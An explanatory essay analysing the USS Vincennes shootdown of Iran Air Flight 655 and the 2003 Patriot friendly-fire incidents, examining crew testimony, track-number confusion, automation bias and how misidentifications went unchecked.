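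One altitude in the testimony suggests that the crew's accounts did share a source. Several crew members recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but one placed it about 15 miles away at that height, another 10 and another 6. A diving aircraft could not have been at the same height at all three distances. The ship's computer did not record the airliner at 7,800 feet until 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. The ship's report that evening described an F-14 at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and descending. Some of the crew may have been remembering the wreckage's altitude or the figure in the report.

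Fogarty offered two explanations for the coordinator's reports. The simpler one is that someone confused range with altitude. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or may have misread the console and swapped the two. The reported figures fit this well. According to Crist, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, and the coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, heard as thousands of feet, would produce exactly that descent. This explanation does not account for the speed of about 450 knots that two crew members recalled, since the computer never held a speed above 385 knots.

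Fogarty's other explanation is psychological. He had asked two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, to consider why the testimony differed from the tapes. They arrived after the hearings had closed, and suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment around the room. The coordinator, who thought the officer running the air-defense team was weak, had also begun to take the lead. Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion of this kind "may have played a major role".

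Scenario fulfillment helps explain why the error made the aircraft look more dangerous and why nobody questioned it. It does less to explain how the error began, since it would fit almost any false report that pointed to an attack. It is also compatible with the first explanation, because a coordinator who expected a dive would be less likely to notice reading out the wrong number.

A U.S. Naval Institute article published five years after the shootdown criticized Fogarty for offering no opinion on whether the operators' statements were truthful. Fogarty did find that the key operators sincerely believed the aircraft was hostile, but that does not establish that their reports of seeing its altitude fall were accurate or truthful. At least four crew members also testified that the airliner had taken off toward the northeast, when it had gone southwest, and Fogarty left the contradiction unresolved.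 Lieutenant William Montford, standing behind Rogers, warned him at about 10:21 that the contact was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. Montford testified that he never saw any sign of a descent.

### Two aircraft called 4474

Rogers gave a different explanation in a book and in interviews with Dotterway. He believed that the descent was real but that a different aircraft was descending.

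On his account, Vincennes first reported the airliner on Link 11 as track 4474. Sides was tracking the same aircraft and reported it as 4131, a number from outside its assigned block. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 without alerting any operator. Outside the Gulf, the destroyer USS Spruance then gave the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet. A British ship, HMS Manchester, brought the jet's track into the southern Gulf network as the airliner was nearing 20 miles from Vincennes. Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and the reply was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

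Cox accepts this version and writes that the report of a descent was true, "but for the wrong aircraft". His sources include Fogarty's report and a 2012 book, and he cites no new recording, so his agreement adds little evidence.

One entry in Fogarty's timeline does support Rogers. In the minute after 10:22, an operator at a fire-control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members recalled similar speeds, 445 and 450 knots, which the airliner never reached.

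Fogarty established that no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131, and concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred on the data link. His finding doesn't address Rogers's claim, which concerns a different number, 4474, that referred to two aircraft one after the other.

Dotterway tried to test the theory with statistics. She plotted 18 altitudes that crew members remembered against time and found a moderate correlation of −0.49, because some people remembered a climb and others a descent. She then removed the recollections that were close to the computer's data and two that fitted neither pattern. The correlation strengthened to −0.84, and to −0.90 when she added the console entry for the distant aircraft. She concluded that eight crew members had probably been seeing the A-6's data. The method cannot support this conclusion, because removing the memories of a climbing aircraft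 necessarily leaves those of a descending one, and the remaining memories would agree just as well if the crew had repeated a single mistake to one another.

The timing also counts against the theory. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the airliner was still more than 20 miles away when Vincennes announced that it would fire, so the announcement came before 4474 is supposed to have reappeared. The number cannot have prompted that first decision, though it could have influenced the order to fire more than a minute later. A more serious problem is that the computer dropped 4474 by about 10:23:45, forty seconds after the operator selected it. On Crowe's timing, the tactical information coordinator started to report a descent only after that, when nobody could have been reading the A-6's altitude from a console. The coordinator also remembered the number changing from 4474 to 4131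 when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away, and so probably did not look up the old one.

The mix-up could still have started the belief that the aircraft was diving. One operator recalled announcing, on a different voice circuit, that the contact was losing height when it was between 25 and 20 miles away, but gave no track number. If that announcement came from a glance at 4474, others may have believed it, and the coordinator may later have seen what everyone expected. The tapes establish that the track number passed from one aircraft to another and that someone aboard looked at the wrong one. There is no voice recording, or testimony from the operator at the fire-control console, to show whether this person told anybody. I think a confusion of range with altitude explains the coordinator's own figures better than the A-6 does, while the A-6 better explains the speed, though no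 source presents this as a settled finding.

### Would the right data have stopped the launch?

Fogarty found that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the Aegis system, he "might not have engaged" the aircraft. Rogers would have seen a climbing aircraft with a civil code and no military reply.

Crowe argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have kept its first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He reasoned that the aircraft would still have been flying toward the ship from a military airfield during a battle, without answering radio warnings. He also thought it unlikely that the altitude report alone had been decisive, whereas Crist wrote that it "may have been pivotal".

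Rogers's conduct gives some support to Fogarty and Crist. He had let the aircraft pass the point where he had said he would fire, so he was apparently still open to evidence that it was harmless, but in the last half minute he heard the opposite. Crowe was right, though, that the computer held more than sensor data. The crew had entered a suspicious label before anyone reported a Mode II reply, and a captain who looked only at the system would have seen that label too.

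Rogers had also moved his best air-defense officer from the post of anti-air warfare coordinator to the seat beside his own. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over as coordinator. Crist concluded that this in effect removed a double check on what the operators were reporting. The officer beside Rogers had to report both the air and surface battles by radio, and Fogarty thought this left him less able to assess the aircraft for himself.

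The Naval Institute article's broadest criticism is that Fogarty's report emphasized how little time Rogers had without examining why. Vincennes had raced toward the boats for half an hour and crossed into Iranian waters, and the Pentagon removed the crossing from the public version of the report. Cox confirms both the crossing and the redaction. A slower approach might have left the crew more time to check the F-14 label, although none of this changes how the label arose.

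Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist sent the air-defense adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Fogarty also asked the Navy to look into making the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft automatically and displaying altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted a senior air-defense officer to confirm any important report, such as a change in altitude, that came just as the captain was about to fire.

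## Why did USS Sides's different assessment of the airliner not count?

The crew of USS Sides, a US frigate about 18 miles northeast of Vincennes, followed Flight 655 on their own radar and saw it climb. Some of the operators decided the aircraft was an airliner, but their captain, Commander David Carlson, did not learn this until after the missiles had hit. Carlson separately decided the aircraft was harmless, although he took it for an F-14. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed Captain Rogers knew more than he did.

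No other US ship in the action could have contradicted Vincennes from its own radar. USS Elmer Montgomery, the frigate fighting the boats alongside Vincennes, never detected the airliner and had no Link 11. A US AWACS plane was flying farther north, but its radar did not reach that part of the Gulf.

### What the operators saw

Sides detected the airliner at 10:18, at a range of about 32 miles. Rear Admiral Fogarty's inquiry for the U.S. Department of Defense collected the crew's recollections, and many of the details were wrong. One operator remembered a speed of 480 knots, about twice the actual speed. The tactical action officer, who ran the combat information center for Carlson, remembered an early altitude of about 10,000 feet, when it was nearer 2,500. But several of them correctly remembered the aircraft climbing, and they recalled its transponder code, 6760, as 6707, 6710 and "6700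 block". Two men aboard Vincennes shared one wrong code, whereas the codes Sides's operators remembered differed from one another and were close to the true one, which is roughly what one would expect if each had read the code and half forgotten it.

Flight 655 flew twice a week, and ships' crews often called it a "Haj" flight, after the Muslim pilgrimage. One operator recalled challenging the aircraft by radio, reading an altitude of 7,000 feet and a code of 6707, and concluding that it was a Haj flight. A second operator also remembered that conclusion and said they had both reported it to the tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it.

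The sources disagree about when this happened. Fogarty put it at 10:21, which fits the altitude of 7,000 feet and would have left about three minutes before the launch. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, which relies heavily on interviews with Carlson, the operators recognized the civil code at almost the instant Vincennes fired. An observer in the room remembered yelling about a commercial aircraft at around 10:23. Fogarty's team began its interviews three days after the shootdown, when everyone knew the aircraft was an airliner, so hindsight may have made some of these memories more definite.

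A radio call Sides made about 40 seconds before the launch is better evidence. It challenged the aircraft on the civil distress frequency and gave its position relative to Vincennes. It apparently also gave the aircraft's code, 6760, so someone aboard Sides probably had the correct code before Vincennes fired. The Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that this was the only warning clear enough that the pilot could not have thought it was for another aircraft. An operator aboard Vincennes was about to send a final warning when he heard another ship's challenge. The code may therefore have been audible aboard Vincennes, but the message was addressed to the pilot, and nobody aboard the cruiser seems to have treated it as evidence of what the aircraft was.

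### What Carlson concluded

Carlson first heard of the aircraft when his tactical action officer told him that Vincennes had designated it an F-14. He asked whether it was emitting radar signals, and it was not. It had not answered warnings from either ship. He then had Sides point its missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. In his experience, this made Iranian military aircraft turn for home, but this aircraft kept coming. Airliners don't normally carry equipment that detects such a radar, so its failure to react suggested that it was an airliner. Carlson did not say that he drew this inference.

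Carlson told his tactical action officer that the aircraft was not a threat, because it was slow and climbing, it had no radar on, it was well within range of Sides's missiles, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. The task force's message about the F-14s at Bandar Abbas partly supports the last argument, because it warned of a greater threat to allied aircraft and did not mention ships. But Vincennes had also received intelligence that an F-14 could be modified to drop bombs. Fogarty recorded that Carlson also based his judgment on how far from Sides the aircraft would pass. Carlson then turned his attention to an Iranian P-3 patrol plane to the west.

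Carlson disagreed with Vincennes about what the aircraft was likely to do, but he accepted its identification of the aircraft as an F-14. He was still calling it an F-14 in the interview as he went back over his reasoning. Cox, the Navy historian, writes that Carlson assessed the aircraft to be a civilian airliner, but neither Fogarty's findings nor Carlson's own account supports this. Part of Carlson's reasoning applied only to Sides, which the aircraft was going to pass at a distance. He knew it was heading almost straight over Vincennes.

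### Why he did not speak

Carlson was looking at the P-3 when he heard Rogers announce by radio that Vincennes would shoot at 20 miles. He was astonished and went through the evidence again, but then began to doubt himself because Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team aboard. "He must know something I don't know," he remembered thinking. He was still trying to work out why he was wrong when Vincennes fired.

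He had already admitted his silence in the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine. He wrote that he had wondered aloud in disbelief but "did not think to push for a reevaluation of IFF", in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. His silence sounds like an oversight in this passage and like deference in the later interview, and both may be true. Carlson was hostile to Rogers, but he had little to gain by admitting his own failure, which makes this part of his account more credible.

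Carlson deferred to Rogers because he assumed that Rogers had better information, even though he thought Rogers was reckless. Aboard Sides, Vincennes was known as "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressiveness, and Carlson and his executive officer had given a thumbs-down when Rogers got permission to fire on the boats. The *Proceedings* article argued that Vincennes had probably provoked that battle, according to Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989).

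Rogers also had more formal authority than Carlson. The task force had made him its anti-air warfare commander, so his job was to assess aircraft for the whole force. At 10:20 or 10:21 (Fogarty's report gives both times), the destroyer squadron's commander ordered Vincennes to take tactical control of Sides, which put Carlson under Rogers's direction. Carlson did not give Rogers's authority as a reason for keeping quiet, and an earlier incident suggests that it need not have stopped him from speaking up.

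On 2 June, Vincennes had taken tactical control of Sides during a standoff with an Iranian frigate that was searching a merchant ship. Rogers ordered Sides to fall in about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Captain Robert Hattan, who was about to hand over command of Sides to Carlson, protested over the radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed, released Sides from Vincennes's control and told the cruiser to back off. Carlson had joined the ship four days earlier and was in the combat information center at the time. (Rogers's book credits Rogers with the caution, but Hattan and Carlson both gave the version told here.)

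A month later, Carlson had a working radio circuit and had seen Hattan use it to object successfully to an order from Vincennes. But that order was to Hattan's own ship, on a matter he could judge as well as Rogers could. Carlson would have had to tell an Aegis cruiser that it was wrong about an aircraft, without knowing that his own operators had evidence of the error.

### Montford's warning and the admiral's agreement

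Aboard Vincennes, Lieutenant William Montford watched the aircraft rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, then called out "possible COMAIR" to Rogers and the air-defense adviser. Rogers had stationed an officer behind the large screens to record events, and from there the officer could also see the adviser's console. Montford was probably that officer, which would explain how he knew the altitude.

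Rogers acknowledged the call, but Fogarty's timeline does not show anyone following it up. The supervisor who reported an F-14 had cited a military code as evidence, while Montford, as far as the record shows, called out only a possibility and did not mention the altitude that had prompted it. Admiral Crowe's review pointed out that nobody else in the room had disputed the F-14 label, but this is weak support for the label because most of them had learned it from the same announcement.

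Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, was aboard his flagship in Bahrain. A minute after reporting the aircraft to him as an F-14, Vincennes's air-defense adviser told Less that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles and asked whether he concurred. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Fogarty listed the three points that Less had considered: Vincennes's reports that the aircraft was an F-14 and that it was inbound, and Less's own instruction to warn it.

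Fogarty concluded that Less could not have verified any of this independently, because he had no usable real-time data link. The adviser who asked for Less's agreement was also responsible for relaying the air picture from Sides and Elmer Montgomery to him by voice. Any disagreement from Sides would therefore have reached Less through Vincennes, unless Carlson had called him directly. The flagship's operations office had airline timetables, but they were not plotted in the room where Less was working. Checking them would have taken time, and Flight 655 was running late anyway.

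Fogarty found that Less had been right to concur, given his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. That may be fair to Less, but his agreement gave Rogers no new information about the aircraft. A working link would probably have let Less's staff see that the aircraft was climbing, though they might well have trusted the F-14 label, as Carlson did.

### Could a warning have stopped the launch?

Carlson told the investigators that there had been enough information to prevent the shootdown if people had processed it properly. He later complained that their report never addressed this, and the public version supports his complaint. Fogarty used information from Sides to confirm the airliner's climb and its code, but none of his published opinions or recommendations addresses why Sides did not pass the information on. Carlson believed that the investigators avoided the question because blaming him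 would have meant blaming Rogers, and then Less for giving permission, but he was guessing at their motives.

Vincennes's defenders addressed whether Rogers acted reasonably on what he had heard, not why Sides's assessment didn't count. Crowe argued that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gun battle until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". His review mentions Sides only as a ship Rogers had to command. Rogers wrote in his book that he asked again about the IFF code just before authorizing the launch, and his crew reaffirmed that it was military. Both men's statements in the U.S. Naval Institute article defend Vincennes, but neither man explains what Rogers would have done if Sides had spoken up.

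Sides had very little data that Vincennes lacked, since Vincennes's Aegis computer held the same climb data and civil code. But Sides had a second radar, and its crew had not read the false Mode II reply. None of the Sides operators whose recollections Fogarty lists reported one. Some of them also knew what a code in the 6700s was likely to mean. Fogarty found that ships in the Gulf learned about civil codes only from information passed down informally by other ships.

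Sides had time to send a message if its operators had identified the flight by 10:21, because a radio call takes a few seconds and Rogers decided to fire between two and three minutes after his announcement. But an operator would have had to tell Carlson about the code, and Carlson would have had to tell Rogers. Carlson said that if his operators had told him, he might have told Rogers that the contact looked like a commercial aircraft. If they recognized the code only as the missiles were leaving, as the Naval Institute article reports, Carlson could have sent only his own opinion that the supposed F-14 was harmless.

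Rogers would have had good reason to discount that opinion, since the aircraft was flying toward his ship and not toward Carlson's. He could have discounted a civil code too, since Iranian military aircraft also replied in the civil mode. The message might also have had to go through the air-defense adviser, who was handling the radio and had accepted the F-14 label early. Montford had already given a warning from a few feet away, and it had no effect.

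A report of the altitude would have been harder to dismiss. Suppose Carlson had radioed at 10:22 that Sides was tracking the aircraft as it climbed through 9,000 feet, with a civil code and no military reply. When the tactical information coordinator began to report a descent a minute or so later, Rogers would have had two contradictory accounts and a reason to have someone check a console. Crowe may have been right to doubt that the altitude alone decided the matter. But Rogers had already held his fire once, and a specific report from a second radar would have had a better chance of stopping him than anything he actually heard.

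## What went wrong in the three Patriot incidents of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators, and a US Air Force F-16 damaged a Patriot radar with a missile. In both Patriot shootdowns, the system displayed an enemy missile and the crew believed it. This differed from the Vincennes case, in which the computer had correct data about Flight 655 but the crew's reports were wrong.

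| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, 24 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Battery took the jet for an anti-radiation missile | Pilot took a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one | Two batteries and their command post saw a ballistic missile |
| Contact between units | Battery reached its battalion only by a radio relay | Not reported | Both batteries in contact with the command post |
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |

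### How Patriot recognizes a missile

Patriot's software classifies a track largely by its flight path. From that path, it can project where a ballistic missile will land and where it came from. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal, so it flies toward the radar that is tracking it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a British board of inquiry, the software also treats the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile. A friendly aircraft can therefore match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile if its transponder is not working and it is descending toward the battery.

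According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer in the battery's control station identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. The battalion command post, which the Army calls the Information and Coordination Central, has no radar of its own. Its tactical director sees the tracks that the batteries send and can order a battery to fire.

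*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that how much the crew has to do depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few chances to influence what it does. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

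The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot faced Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the system.

In 2003 the label also determined whether firing was part of a battery's mission. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no general air-defense role. If the software had labelled the Tornado an aircraft, shooting at it would have been outside the battery's mission.

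### A Tornado with a silent transponder

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair returning from Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a track marked as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track and got no reply, so they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

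The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and that nothing in the cockpit had warned the crew. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. Riggs (2004), a Dallas television journalist who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion, reports in *Blue On Blue* that soldiers first heard that the dead airmen were at fault. The board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched the IFF off.

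The silent transponder was only part of the reason the aircraft looked like a missile. The board found that the criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It thought the Army should have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was known to have. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, so no track labeled as one was ever an Iraqi missile.

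The battery, which the board described as operating autonomously, still had some contact with its battalion. Its communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters and other units by radio relay through a nearby battery that had voice and data links. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis (McCarthy, 2013), shows the relay as a voice connection. The crew could talk to headquarters through the other battery, but they had no data link and could not see the wider air picture. For example, an identification from an AWACS plane could not have appeared on their screen.

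The board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friend with a broken transponder. It also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, and that poor communications might have contributed to this. The missing codes probably mattered less than the lack of a wider picture, because the Tornado would not have answered in Mode 1 either if a power failure had silenced its whole transponder.

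Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The board says about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. They may have been timing different parts of the engagement. The crew might have been able to ask headquarters about the track in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms.

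US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

The next day, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board counts this among Patriot's fratricide incidents, although here the pilot misidentified the battery. A lock-on shows a pilot that a radar is tracking the aircraft but does not prove which side the radar belongs to.

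StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was watching the screen when the radar locked on. Central Command's early account doesn't mention this. The published accounts don't establish what label Patriot had given the F-16.

### A ballistic missile that was not there

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired at anything. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

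Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid when a battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command post. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence from a Central Command summary. The command post accepted the report and designated the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. All three crews grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two Patriot missiles hit White's jet and killed him.

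Three units agreed, but their evidence came from at most two radars, because the command post knew only what the batteries sent it. Riggs, who had left by then and relied on Army sources, identifies the second battery as Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. Its screen showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point at the battery's own position, and a symbol meaning that several batteries were tracking the missile. The soldiers had seen many false missile tracks in the previous weeks, but none that looked like this. Riggs's sources mention further corroboration of a launch but don't say what it was.

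### Which radars produced the false track?

Central Command's summary says that both batteries detected the jet and took it for a missile, but does not explain why. Hawley writes that the track was false and that investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference. If so, there was nothing at the position the crews thought they were firing at. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a version of the Patriot missile that turns on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker found White's F/A-18 and no ballistic missile.

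The Army command in charge of the batteries gave interference as a possible cause in its own history of the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed a mechanism. A radar works out an object's distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If a second radar of the same type is tracking the same aircraft, the first may receive an echo of the second one's pulse and mistake it for its own. It then measures from the wrong starting time and places a "ghost" at the wrong distance:

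$$\text{error in distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c\,\Delta t + \Delta R\right)$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is how much later the second radar sent its pulse, and Δ*R* is how much farther the aircraft is from the second radar than from the first. A delay of 100 microseconds puts the ghost about 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. If the delay shrinks by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost appears to approach 1,500 meters per second faster than the aircraft, which would make a jet look like a ballistic missile.

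Batteries that stood close together would have been more likely to pick up each other's signals. The defense analyst John Pike, quoted in MIT Technology Review, thought the Army had used the batteries in Iraq in ways it had not practiced in peacetime. But the interference explanation is a guess, as Postol says in his title, and no public account establishes which radars interfered with each other. Riggs reports that the battalion's data recorders were broken, so investigators could not replay what the crews saw.

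Under either explanation, the second battery was not an independent check on the first. If both radars had detected White's jet, the same software could have misclassified the same flight path twice. If Postol was right, the two radars may have created the false track together.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

According to The Washington Post, the command post ordered the launch. Hawley writes that the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley's version is more convincing because Riggs's sources also describe an order to ready the launchers that set off an automatic launch. The ambiguous order bypassed the standby rule, which was meant to give people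 a second look.

The operators could have opened a display of track data to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources say the Patriot missiles launched before anyone had checked.

At another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles to the south, the software relabeled the second F/A-18 in White's flight from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Alpha's officers had orders to launch but held their fire to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. They were farther from the front and had more time. The next day, Echo had lost contact with the command post when its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire in that situation, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

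An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because it relied on hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls for the incidents:

- Mode 4 IFF worked badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it.
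- Air-defense units lacked situational awareness, an adequate knowledge of what was happening around them. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis did not routinely exchange and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic procedure, its displays and its software were a poor match for the war in Iraq.

The IFF failure explains much of the Tornado case but little of the F/A-18 case. No published account reports that White's transponder had failed, and a reply from his jet might not have removed a ghost track several kilometers away. Better communications might have helped in both cases, but in the F/A-18 case the batteries and the command post could already talk to one another, so they would have needed a link to a different kind of sensor.

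The third shortfall is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the software gave a false missile label only once in every 10,000 friendly sorties. The war's 41,000 coalition sorties would then produce about four false labels, against nine real missiles. The share of missile labels that were false would be:

$$\frac{41{,}000 \times 0.0001}{41{,}000 \times 0.0001 + 9} = \frac{4.1}{13.1} \approx 31\%$$

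If a system correctly identified 99.99% of friendly flights, nearly a third of its missile reports would still be wrong. To bring that share below 1%, it could misidentify only one in about 450,000 friendly sorties. The board pointed out that some 60 deployed batteries had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error would probably happen at some point.

The real error rate was probably much higher than in this example. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 200, about 96% of missile tracks were false. Crews recognized most of the false tracks in time, sometimes barely. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw a contractor burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

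Hawley instead calculated the share of actual firings that hit friendly aircraft. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were fratricides. The true rate is very uncertain with so few engagements (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%), but the Army considered 18% unacceptable.

Confirmation by a second battery can greatly reduce false labels if the two batteries err independently. If each mislabelled one friendly sortie in 10,000, both would mislabel the same sortie only once in 100 million. But if the cause of one battery's error also misled the second battery half the time, both would be wrong once in 20,000 sorties, or about twice in this war.

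### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how these incidents had happened. He worried about what he called an "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley traced this trust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could. It drilled them in routines and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to Hawley, this produced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence. An Army board of inquiry also concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

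Hawley had an interest in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But his warning predated the incidents, and one of the Army's own investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The account explains less well why Alpha Battery held its fire. If its officers had similar training, trust alone cannot have caused the shootdown, and the lack of time at Echo must have mattered too. Some crews may have learned to be suspicious from the first of the false tracks, but Echo's track looked more credible than the others, and the soldiers believed it was seconds from hitting them.

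*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. Contractors design a system in a fixed sequence of steps, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled one early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. A display that showed a track's speed only on request may have contributed to the second shootdown, though this doesn't show that a bad interface caused either one. The same lack of contact between soldiers and programmers led to a different failure in 1991, when a Patriot failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran. The computer's timing drifted when crews left it running for long periods, and specialists who knew of the problem had not expected anyone to do that.

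Airspace planning is another possible explanation for the Tornado's loss. The pilot followed the published procedure for returning to base, but the procedure did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors as extra protection, since even rare IFF failures could lead to a shootdown. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a critic named Coyle argued for much stricter rules of engagement if Patriot could not tell a plane from a missile. Such rules would have added little risk in a war where the coalition controlled the sky, but they could be dangerous against an enemy that fired many missiles.

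Several of these explanations can be true of the Tornado at once. A working transponder would have prevented the launch, and a different route, narrower criteria or a longer wait might have too. Fewer apply to the F/A-18, for which the surest safeguards would have been to check the track's speed and to give an order that could not be mistaken for permission to fire.

### What changed afterward

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without specific approval, even in self-defense. This prevented another shootdown, but it also largely removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves no time to request approval. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

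Britain's air force commander recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to show every kind of failure. The Army installed satellite radios at Patriot battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies and correlates tracks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The radios gave command posts a better connection to higher headquarters, but they would not have given the battery that shot down the Tornado the link it lacked to its own battalion.

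A larger software update followed, along with a Fire Coordination Center where a bigger battalion team would control launches. Hawley's group watched the Army test both in 2006. Simulated fratricides, and conditions that could lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly correlated tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". In its request to release the software, the Army mostly ignored the problems with operators and training. It later developed IBCS, a new command network that connects radars and launchers of different types.

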